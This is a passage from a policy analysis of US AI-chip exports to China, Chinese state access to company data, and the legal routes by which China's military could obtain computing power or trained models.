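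Beijing then asked companies not to buy the H20. Nvidia had thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if restrictions eased, but it took in only about $60 million from licensed sales, according to *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片* in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. In September 2025 the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China, and to cancel their orders, and Huang said he was "disappointed".

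The H200 met similar resistance. After Trump agreed to the sales in December 2025, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered requiring companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200 (Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)). By May 2026, Nvidia had earned nothing from the chip in China. After visiting Beijing that month, Trump said Xi had not agreed to the purchases because he wanted to build up Chinese chipmakers, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%*.

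Beijing relented slightly in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for running models, CNA reported, citing The Information. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The first sales followed, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the quarter to 25 October.

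That was about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, as Eastland and Ford calculated in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. China once supplied as much as 20% of that revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*. Nvidia has not disclosed how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200 (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

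Chinese companies bought more as soon as they had permission. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. So the companies are dependent in roughly the sense Lutnick meant. But the government is limiting that dependence by reserving American chips for the hardest work and protecting the market for Chinese ones. This is close to what Amodei predicted.

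Huang could reply that Beijing behaves this way because of American bans. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). Both facts are consistent with his warning that bans strengthen Chinese competitors, but Beijing's own import limits could explain them equally well. Because the two governments restricted the trade at the same time, the effects are hard to separate.

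The episode also somewhat supports the critics' view of state power. The CAC told some of China's richest companies to give up chips they wanted, and judging by Nvidia's sales figures, they mostly obeyed. But governments ordinarily control imports, and doing so is very different from ordering a company to work for the army. The orders concerned commercial companies, so they don't show what the PLA buys.

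### What Chinese companies lose without American chips

How much computing China would lose if H200 licences were refused depends heavily on how many of the chips Beijing would otherwise let in. The Institute for Progress puts China's total AI computing at about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The 200,000 H200s that Beijing seemed ready to accept would equal about 4% of that, and the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong about 13%. These percentages are rough. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 2.8 million, with a stated accuracy of only within an order of magnitude.

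Nvidia and its American competitor AMD applied to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, but Washington approved just under 880,000, according to data that a House committee released in November. Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of about 950,000.

Chips rented abroad are a larger part of the supply. The Institute for Progress counted the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third of the projected 8.8 million total. The forecast predates the November rule on remote access, so it indicates what China stood to gain if Washington had not restricted renting.

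Renting matters most for training. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's AI computing but a third of the computing in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would add slightly more than a month to the delay in China's advanced computing by the end of 2028. The length of the delay depends on enforcement, which is very uncertain. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

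Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", including companies that had started leasing early. Alibaba was more cautious. It warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, but said it was still assessing the consequences. Executives usually dislike telling shareholders about delays, so Lau's admission is fairly credible. But he also expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run and said the industry was progressing very fast.

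Smaller developers may suffer more. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the start-up Moonshot's operations, who said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen at first, but said the move to Chinese hardware could later make China's industry less vulnerable.

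A cut in computing power slows AI progress by a smaller proportion. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months. It attributed much of the narrowness of this gap to distillation from better models. A refusal that removed a tenth of China's computing power might therefore delay its developers by a few weeks.

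None of these companies was describing the PLA, which has good reason not to run secret work in a Malaysian data centre. The rule on renting would therefore affect it mainly by delaying the civilian models it might adopt. A unit that already runs an open-weight model on one server could keep using it. Refusing sales to Alibaba would hardly affect the PLA if it mainly needs servers of that kind. But if it needs the newest models, slowing Alibaba down would also slow the PLA, even if Alibaba could legally refuse an order from the state.

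## Whether the Chinese state obtains company data in practice

How easily a Chinese company could refuse the state matters less if companies already hand over the data it wants. The most serious public allegation that a company does this comes from the White House and concerns Alibaba.

### The White House memo on Alibaba

On 15 November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo that accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. Barchart's *White House memo alleges Alibaba aided Chinese military cyber operations* dates the memo to 1 November, just after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Officials alleged that the company gave the government and the PLA customer data and AI services, and that its employees passed on knowledge of software flaws that have no fix yet, known as "zero-days".

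Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025) quotes a passage alleging that the customer data included "IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records". Without reading anyone's messages, an intelligence service could use IP addresses and WiFi information to place a person in a particular building, and payment records to learn whom they deal with. Trivium summarised the claim as access to American users' data, but the quoted passage refers only to "customer data", which could equally mean data about Chinese shoppers.

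The White House memo on Alibaba included declassified top-secret intelligence, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. But the Financial Times could not verify the claims, and Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) noted that the memo gave no details of the alleged targets. The press reports also do not establish whether anyone ordered Alibaba to help, and the argument about Chinese law depends on whether someone did.

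Alibaba called the allegations "completely false" and blamed a "rogue voice" trying to undermine Trump's trade deal with China, according to SpaceDaily's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025). A Chinese embassy spokesman repeated Beijing's promise about data held abroad, which would not cover records stored in Hangzhou. The foreign ministry denied asking Alibaba to help with unlawful data collection or storage, according to MLex's *China denies report alleging Alibaba aided military data collection* (2025), but that denial would not cover a request under the Data Security Law, which would be lawful in China.

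Alibaba's lawsuit over its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies has since produced a public court record. The record consists mostly of news reports, according to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026). The reports cover Alibaba's censorship software, its data-centre partnership with the state-owned operator China Mobile, and a satellite-positioning venture with the state arms maker Norinco, in which Alibaba gave up its 50% share in 2018. Global Voices does not mention any document in the record showing that customer data was transferred to the PLA.

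The government may have kept its intelligence out of the public file, so this is only mild evidence against the memo. The same administration approved Alibaba as a buyer of H200s. Officials may have doubted the memo, or they may have believed it and thought the chips would make little difference. The allegation deserves some weight because American intelligence agencies can see things that journalists cannot, but outsiders cannot check it.

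### Software flaws and the industry ministry

The claim about software flaws is easier to assess because China has a published rule on reporting them. Three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued it in July 2021. Under Article 7, a company that supplies network hardware or software must send MIIT the details of any flaw in its products within two days of learning of it. The details include the affected version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could cause, according to the translation in the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* lists the deadline as still in force.

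Two days is usually too short to write and distribute a fix, so the ministry learns of many flaws while attackers could still use them. The rule also requires MIIT's platform to forward each report to a police information centre and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced where the reports could go next. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and shares the contents with partner organisations, including the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and Beijing Topsec, a security company that Cary and Del Rosso describe as a known PLA contractor. A flaw that a company reports to a civilian regulator can therefore reach an intelligence service without anyone invoking the National Intelligence Law.

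The researchers worked from published rules and membership lists, and did not trace an individual report from a company to a hacker. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can log in to MIIT's platform, and the researchers could not confirm which members see which reports. They found signs that manufacturers were not getting the information. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company said it was sending MIIT its own flaws but receiving no reports from other researchers in return.

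The Ministry of State Security also learns of security flaws from companies that volunteer to report them. It runs a separate database whose 151 member companies must together submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. Cary and Del Rosso calculated these minimums from the membership terms and could not count actual submissions. The database offers members money, honorary titles and preferential access to government contracts, according to Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline*.

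How the state uses the flaws is less certain. Recorded Future, an American security company, found in 2017 that the intelligence ministry had probably delayed adding severe flaws to its public database so that Chinese hackers could use them first. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the new rule was a likely reason for a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-day flaws. But researchers caught Chinese groups using twelve such flaws in 2023 and five in 2024. Recorded Future thinks China is probably stockpiling them. That is possible, but the number could also have fallen because hackers were relying on older flaws or because investigators were missing more attacks.

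In a case involving the rule, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, on 24 November 2021 about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that developers had built into thousands of programs. The flaw became public on 9 December. According to the Chinese government's statement in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official American inquiry, Alibaba informed MIIT on 13 December, 19 days after the engineer told Apache.

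MIIT then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, according to TechNode's *Regulator suspends cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud* (2021). Alibaba may not have broken the rule, because Apache makes Log4j and Article 10 only "encourages" people who find flaws in someone else's product to tell the state. The two-day deadline might have applied if Alibaba's own products contained Log4j. Alibaba Cloud did not contest the decision and promised to improve its compliance, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*.

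An engineer at one of China's largest companies followed international custom by warning the software's maker of the flaw first, which suggests that the state does not automatically get everything Chinese companies know. But the ministry punished the company, and other companies will have noticed. The Cyber Safety Review Board examined classified information and found no evidence that Chinese state hackers had used the flaw before it became public. It also asked the Chinese government about the sanction and got no answer.

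Flaw reports show that information companies must give to an ordinary regulator can reach the security services, and the evidence for this is much better than the evidence for the White House memo's claims. The reports contain technical information and no customer records, so they do not confirm the rest of the memo.

### DeepSeek's users

American claims about DeepSeek concern data from users of its chatbot. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2025, reported that the app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. According to CyberScoop, the data includes chat histories, device details and users' typing rhythms.

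DeepSeek's own privacy policy states that it stores users' data in China. The committee wrote that DeepSeek's links to Chinese companies were "heightening the risk" that foreign adversaries could gain access, as quoted in The Washington Times (2025). The risk is real, because TikTok argues that Chinese officials cannot demand data held abroad, and DeepSeek cannot make that argument about data it keeps in China. But the committee did not document a case in which an official obtained a user's chats.

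In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official produced no documents, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices. The official also said that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). If DeepSeek did so willingly, that is a reason to distrust it in particular, but it would be little evidence of what the law could make a reluctant company do.

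South Korea's privacy regulator concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' information, including the text of their prompts, to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek said it had used the company's service to improve security and the user experience, and it stopped sending the prompts. The regulator did not find that the data had gone on to the Chinese state.

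### ByteDance: employees and the state

In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees looking for the source of leaks to the press had improperly obtained data on several TikTok users, including journalists from the Financial Times and BuzzFeed. The employees had checked IP addresses to see whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff. The company dismissed four employees, two in China and two in the United States.

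The employees were protecting ByteDance's secrets, and there is no sign that an official directed them. But their conduct shows that people inside the company could track a particular foreigner and that its controls did not stop them. Six months earlier, BuzzFeed had reported, based on recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. An intelligence officer who recruited one of those engineers might not need to make a formal request to the company.

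Public evidence of state requests is much weaker. In 2023, Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance executive who sued the company over his dismissal, alleged that a Party committee inside ByteDance had special access to user data and had used it in 2018 to monitor protesters in Hong Kong. ByteDance called his claims baseless. This is the most direct public allegation of state access at the company, but it comes from one man in a dispute with it.

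In January 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld the law forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned. The Court found it reasonable to infer that China might use its relationship with ByteDance to get Americans' data, even if it had not yet done so. It based the decision on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed. The ruling therefore supports a precaution against future access but does not establish whether China has already obtained the data.

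### The credit data that Alibaba and Tencent withheld

The best-known case of Chinese technology companies refusing to give the state data concerns consumer loans. In 2018 China's central bank licensed Baihang Credit to pool records from online lenders, so a lender could see how much an applicant already owed elsewhere. Affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent each owned 8% of Baihang. The Financial Times reported in September 2019 that both groups were nevertheless refusing to hand over their customers' loan data.

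The companies had a good commercial reason not to share their records. Ant Group knew how people shopped and whether they paid their bills, so it could lend to those whom banks turned away. Sharing the records would have helped its competitors. The central bank had no quick way to make the companies share the data, even though it regulated their payment businesses.

The resistance ended after the authorities halted Ant's share sale in November 2020. In April 2021 regulators ordered Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision and to end its monopoly on information. That September, about two years after the reported refusal, Ant's consumer-credit service, Huabei, said it was starting to send borrowers' records to the central bank's credit database.

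Large companies could evidently ignore a regulator while the matter was mainly commercial and the leadership had other priorities, but not once the leadership turned against Ant. Their earlier behavior makes it harder to believe that every Chinese company hands over whatever any official asks for. It is poor evidence of how companies would respond to a state security officer, whose request would be secret and could lead to a manager's detention.

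The state's attempt to create a market for company data is a milder example. Cory told the congressional commission that China's first data exchange, which opened in Guiyang in 2015, traded less than 5 million yuan a year before officials restructured it. He attributed the failure of such schemes mainly to unclear ownership rules and the state's security restrictions. Companies had little reason to put valuable data on the exchange, despite the government's enthusiasm for it.

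### Pressure without a data request

Regulators could end the dispute over credit records without the Data Security Law because they had other means of pressure, some of which work without a written order.

The Party's constitution calls for a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for it to operate. Much of the branches' work is mundane. Global Voices reports that Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, has more than 300 branches for its delivery workers, which offer job training and cheap meals and accommodation. But senior managers who are Party members also owe obedience to the Party, so the Party can instruct them without going through the board. When regulators closed a ByteDance joke app in April 2018 for vulgar content, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen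 Party-building and hire thousands more content reviewers.

The state also buys small stakes in companies, often 1%, that carry special rights such as a board seat. These stakes are known as golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance says the arrangement doesn't affect TikTok. Global Voices reports a similar arrangement at Youku, Alibaba's video service, involving a fund set up by the CAC. A state-appointed director could learn a great deal about a company's data. But the best-known golden shares are in media businesses, and their most obvious purpose is to control what the public sees.

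Licences give officials power over a company's revenue. The authorities approved no new video games between late July 2021 and April 2022, and Tencent, the country's largest games company, had to wait months longer for its first approval. The freeze was part of a campaign against gaming by children, and there is no evidence that officials wanted Tencent's data. Still, a company waiting for permission to sell its next product has a strong reason to cooperate if another department asks for data.

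The state also gets information through ordinary supervision. Since 2025, companies that handle the personal data of more than 10 million people have had to conduct a compliance audit every two years, and a separate rule requires them to report security incidents promptly. Cory argues that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is acting as a regulator or for the Communist Party, because it is both a regulator and a Party body.

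The campaign that followed Jack Ma's October 2020 speech went well beyond halting the share sale. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months, and regulators fined Alibaba US$2.75 billion for forcing merchants to choose between its platform and its competitors'. The fine was about 37,000 times the maximum for refusing a data request under the Data Security Law. Alibaba had in fact restricted its merchants, so the fine was not simply revenge for the speech, but a manager deciding whether to refuse an official would still remember what happened to Ma.

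In these examples, the authorities wanted control over content, competition or finance. None is a known case of officials using the same pressure to get data for the PLA, but such pressure might leave no formal request for a journalist or court to find.

### Why so few cases are public

Chinese security agencies do obtain some data from companies. In April 2004, 13 years before the National Intelligence Law was passed, Beijing's state security bureau sent Yahoo's Chinese business a notice asking for information about an email account. The account belonged to Shi Tao, a journalist who had sent a foreign website the government's instructions on covering the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Yahoo complied, and in 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. Yahoo said it had to obey Chinese law.

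The public learned of Yahoo's role because the court's verdict mentioned the information Yahoo had supplied. Most intelligence requests would not lead to a customer's trial and a published verdict. If the PLA wanted to know which hotels American officials used, for example, it would have no reason to tell anyone where it got the records. The company and its employees would also be legally required to keep the request secret.

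Chinese companies also generally do not publish counts of government data requests, which would give outsiders a rough idea of the scale. TikTok is a partial exception, but its figures do not cover Douyin, ByteDance's version of the app in China.

A year with no public case of Chinese agencies secretly requesting foreigners' data is only weak evidence that they made no such requests. Suppose they made 100 requests a year, each with a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance of a year with no public case would still be 37% (0.99^100), compared with 100% if they made no requests. One such year should therefore raise the odds that there were no requests, rather than 100 requests, by a factor of only 2.7. If the alternative were ten requests a year, the factor would be 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

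The lack of known cases does not support the critics either, since one would expect it both if the secrecy worked and if there were nothing to hide. Secrecy also sometimes fails. Recorded Future describes how leaked files from i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor, revealed that it had sold hacking services to government customers. If companies had been handing over foreigners' data in bulk for many years, one might expect a similar leak by now, though it is hard to say how strongly.

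### Evidence that would decide the question

The most useful evidence would be a written request for data like the one Yahoo received. It would need to identify the agency, the company and the data, and preferably the legal article or the official who approved the request. A request from a military intelligence agency would be especially informative, because Yahoo's came from a civilian agency.

The US government could also release more of the intelligence behind the Alibaba memo. Without exposing its sources, it might be able to say whether the customers were American, when the transfers took place and whether the company's management knew. Management's knowledge matters because an employee who secretly sold flaws to the PLA would be a very different problem from a board that approved a transfer.

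An independent auditor could help protect data stored abroad by recording which employees in China opened a foreign customer's file and when. But these records would not cover what an employee did after reading the file, so the auditor might find nothing wrong even if someone had photographed the screen for an intelligence officer.

The best evidence against state access would be a documented case in which a company refused a security agency and suffered no serious punishment. Such a case would be much stronger evidence than the denials from Alibaba and ByteDance, since a company with a duty of secrecy would probably deny complying whether or not it had.

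## How a duty to share data could give the military computing power

If a Chinese company gave the state every record it held, the state would gain data but no computing power. The access provisions in Chinese law do not mention the use of chips, which people often overlook when they cite those provisions to argue that selling chips is dangerous.

A duty to share data can give the military the results of computing that a company has already done, but not the use of its chips for future work. Computing is the use of chips for a period of time, and nobody can copy it or save it for later. Data include records such as customers' locations and satellite photographs. A trained model is also data in law, because it is a file of parameters, but producing it takes a great deal of computing. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 to 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive, while training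 it in the earlier example took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who copies the file gets the benefit of those operations without having to repeat them.

The military could benefit from a company's chips by requisitioning them, renting time on them, obtaining models the company has already trained, or having the company train military systems on its own data.

### How much computing military tasks need

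At 40% of its peak speed, as in the earlier training example, one H200 performs about 10²¹ operations in 30 days.

| H200s running for 30 days | Operations | Roughly enough to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 8 × 10²¹ | Adapt an existing model with 100 billion parameters, using up to 14 billion tokens of new text |
| 758 | 8 × 10²³ | Train a small model with 13 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens |
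| 25,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 |
| 150,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Train most of the leading models of 2026 |

One server can adapt a model because someone else has already done the original training. Its eight H200s do not have enough memory to update all 100 billion parameters at once, so engineers usually leave those parameters unchanged and train a much smaller set added to the model. The same server could process about 40 billion tokens of intercepted messages or captured documents in a month, since running a model takes less computation than training it. Generating text is slower because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

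A laboratory with 758 chips, about the number at which Washington's November rule on remote access applies, could train a larger model if it had several months. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, an Nvidia chip for China that computes as fast as the H200 but has slower links between chips. The same training would take 758 H200s about five months.

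Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An H200 is as fast as an H100, which is about three times as fast as an A100. Several Chinese internet companies have each obtained 10,000 H200s, so each could repeat the run in about eleven weeks.

Newer models need more computing power to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the rate assumed here, 150,000 H200s would reach 10²⁶ in under three weeks, and 10,000 would need nearly ten months. These figures leave out failed runs and experiments, which can use a lot of computing,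 but training with 8-bit numbers could cut the time by up to half.

The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) describes an article published in the PLA's newspaper on 1 September 2026, in which AI takes over data processing, operational planning and target identification. Target identification probably needs the least computing power of the three. Training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the 1.3 million pictures in the usual benchmark takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two hours on one H200. Current military systems are likely to be larger, but a drone has to run the trained network on a small onboard chip, which limits the network's size.

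Data processing mostly means running existing models, so the number of servers depends on how much data there is to process. The computing power needed for planning is harder to estimate. A planning assistant for one headquarters could run on a single server, but the quality of its advice would depend on the model, and a better model might require a very large training run. The same is true of finding unknown software flaws. But the military does not have to train such a model itself if a company has already done so for commercial reasons.

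### Requisition in a mobilisation

China has laws that let the state take machines, but they cover defence mobilisation, not data. The main one is the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, which the legislature revised on 28 August 2026 with effect from 1 October. Article 13 allows the legislature's Standing Committee to decide on general or partial mobilisation when sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are under threat, according to the text on the Communist Party website 党建网, *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The president then issues the order.

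Under Article 14, if a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary mobilisation measures themselves and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

Once the state has decided to mobilise, governments at county level and above can take civilian resources. Article 63 limits this power to cases where the state's reserves cannot meet the need in time. The National People's Congress's April 2026 draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations or individuals own or use for production, services and daily life. A data centre full of H200s easily fits this definition, even if the company only leases the machines, but a model's parameters fit it poorly because the listed items are physical.

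To take the servers lawfully, the PLA must go through the government. Thorne (2024) described the procedure under the old law to a US congressional commission: the military submits a request, the government coordinates its offices and sends the owner an order, and the authorities compensate the owner for damage and other direct losses. The April draft kept this sequence and required the government to give the owner a receipt. The National People's Congress also provided that if a company refuses or delays, the government sets a deadline, and if the company misses it, the government can enforce the order and fine the company.

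The law had let the state requisition property, which means returning it after use. The revision also lets the state expropriate property, which means keeping it. The law now allows both, although the Institute for the Study of War described expropriation as replacing requisition. Even before the revision, Article 51 of the National Defence Law let the state "expropriate or requisition" organisations' equipment and facilities for mobilisation, according to the translation in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020).

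The military would also need the engineers who keep thousands of chips working together. Article 60 of the mobilisation law requires telecommunications and cybersecurity companies, among others, to perform defence service, according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026). A cloud company would probably count as a telecommunications company, since China licenses cloud computing as a telecommunications service. Article 49 also requires suppliers of technology, data and software for military production to put that work first once mobilisation begins.

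Commentators disagree about how easily Beijing could use these powers. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the new wording may allow mobilisation short of war. The law does not define "development interests", and Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, argues that the phrase could cover sanctions and export controls. On that reading, an American chip ban could help justify requisitioning American chips. *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in the state-backed Global Times, rejects the claim that the revision lowers the threshold for war and presents it as an update for changed conditions. Kwiatkowski is right that the phrase is broad, but mobilisation would disrupt the economy and alarm other governments, so Beijing would be unlikely to declare it just to get servers.

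Berliner Zeitung's *China* reports that Carl Thayer, an Asia specialist at the University of New South Wales, said Beijing could draw on civilian resources without restriction in a conflict. The law does contain restrictions, including the condition about reserves, but a company could hardly expect a Chinese court to enforce them during a war.

Organisation may be a bigger obstacle than law. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs, and a Beijing defence think tank warned that civilian resources remain "potential" if the state cannot quickly identify and organise them (Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*). Chips should be easier to mobilise than drones, because a few companies hold thousands of them in buildings that already have power, cooling and staff, and the military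 could use them over a network without moving them.

Requisition would give the PLA more computing power than the other three routes, potentially every H200 in mainland China. In a short war, the PLA would probably use the chips to run models for many more officers and systems, since a large training run might finish too late. An American ban on sales at that point would not affect chips already in the country, so the PLA's gain would depend on how many China had accumulated.

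The location of the chips matters more than the buyer's nationality. Kwiatkowski points out that the law has no exemption for foreign-owned companies, so an American firm's servers in Shanghai would be as exposed as Alibaba's. Deutsche Welle reported that a Chinese spokesperson told Taiwanese companies not to worry because the law sets clear conditions and procedures, but the spokesperson did not say they were exempt. A Chinese county government cannot seize a server in Malaysia, but the state could still press the owner's Chinese parent company to let the military log in.

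In peacetime, the state's powers over equipment are much weaker. The National People's Congress added a duty for organisations to supply information for surveys of what they could contribute in a mobilisation, so officials could keep a list of who holds H200s and where. Article 7 of the mobilisation law provides for the collection of data closely related to mobilisation, but it requires collection to follow the law and does not itself order any company to hand over data. Datenna, which sells background checks on Chinese companies, therefore goes too far in concluding that no meaningful legal barrier remains between company data and the military.

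The April draft left requisition for military exercises and training to separate rules, which may allow some borrowing without a mobilisation. The nearest equivalent among the laws on state access is Article 17 of the National Intelligence Law, which lets intelligence officers use or requisition vehicles, communication equipment and premises. "Communication equipment" more naturally means telephones and radios, though an officer could try to argue that it covers an AI server.

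### Renting computing by contract

In peacetime, a military institute can rent computing power under an ordinary contract, like any other customer, so no official has to order a company to provide it. The institute logs in over a network and runs its own programs, and it can use the chips to train or run AI models for as long as it pays.

The price would be manageable. At the October price of about US$900,000 for an eight-chip server, 758 H200s would cost about $85 million. For a cloud company that spread this over four years, it would come to less than $2 million a month, before electricity, staff and profit.

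Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle. A military unit would hesitate to put classified radar recordings on machines that a company's engineers can inspect. It could ask for separate servers, or use the cloud only for unclassified work such as training on public satellite images. It could also rent through a university or a contractor, and the cloud company might then believe it had no military customers.

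The state-access laws matter if the company wants to refuse, for example because its American licence forbids military use. Even then, the institute might instead be able to use China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which forbids organisations to carry out foreign governments' discriminatory restrictions against Chinese organisations and lets those harmed sue. A cloud company that turned away the institute because of an American restriction might face such a lawsuit, although it could argue that it was only honouring a contract with its supplier.

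### Obtaining trained models

The military can use an open-weight model without a contract or a legal demand. Once DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them, run the model offline and adapt it. The company cannot take the parameters back and may never learn who has them. If its licence forbids military use, it would be unlikely to discover a breach, let alone enforce the ban on the PLA. American open-weight models are just as easy to copy, so this route does not depend on Chinese law.

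The military gets a model whose training may have used thousands of chips for months. It still needs its own chips to run the model, but one server can be enough. Eight H200s have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total, so they can hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, with a little memory left for running it. Using four bits per parameter would halve the space the model needs, but usually makes its output somewhat worse.

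Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that the mobilisation system treats models such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, as a "mobilizable asset". She was writing about the April draft, which extended duties of stockpiling and priority supply to data and software. Her point matters for models that companies keep private and for the engineers who could improve them, but it adds little for a model that is free to download, because the PLA can use it without mobilisation.

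A company keeps more control over a model if it does not publish the model's parameters. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing them, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Unless it steals the file, the military can get the model only through Alibaba. It could pay to send questions to the model on Alibaba's servers, but Alibaba could see them. With its own copy, the military could keep its work secret, adapt the model, and continue using it even if Alibaba withdrew the service.

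Alibaba could agree by contract to provide a copy of the parameters. If it refused, the state-access laws would matter a great deal, because the parameters are data. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, the police or a state security organ could demand the file if they needed it to protect national security. "National security" is broad, but the article reads more naturally as a power to collect evidence than as one to acquire software. Military intelligence agencies cannot use Article 35 and would have to rely on Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law.

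A company would have strong commercial reasons not to hand over the parameters of a leading model. They are among its most valuable secrets, and an official's copy could leak to a competitor. The Data Security Law fines a company at most about US$74,000 for refusing a data demand. That would hardly influence the company's decision, so the state would have to rely on detention, licences or a private call to the chief executive. Both sides might prefer a compromise in which Alibaba runs the model for the military on separate machines.

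A copy also loses value as better models appear. To keep up, the military would have to ask for each new version or adapt the old one itself. A single secret demand would give it a useful tool for months or perhaps years, but not Alibaba's ability to train the next model.

### Training military systems on company data and chips

Some company data would be valuable for training military systems. A delivery company's drones might record how wind affects flight between tall buildings, and a map service has records of which roads trucks use. Voice recordings in local dialects could improve the transcription of intercepted calls. The military may have too little of this data, and buying more chips would not provide it.

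If the state obtains a company's files under an access law, it can train a model on its own machines, without the company's chips. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about nine days to send over a connection of 10 billion bits a second, so even a large video collection can be moved. Training at the company is more convenient, because the data are already there and the engineers know how to clean them. The company could also keep the raw data and hand over only the finished model.

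But making an unwilling company do this work requires more than a right to its data. Article 35 of the Data Security Law covers obtaining data and does not mention training models on it. The duty of support in Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law is the better legal basis, and military intelligence agencies can invoke it too. Lending a server or a few engineers could plausibly count as support.

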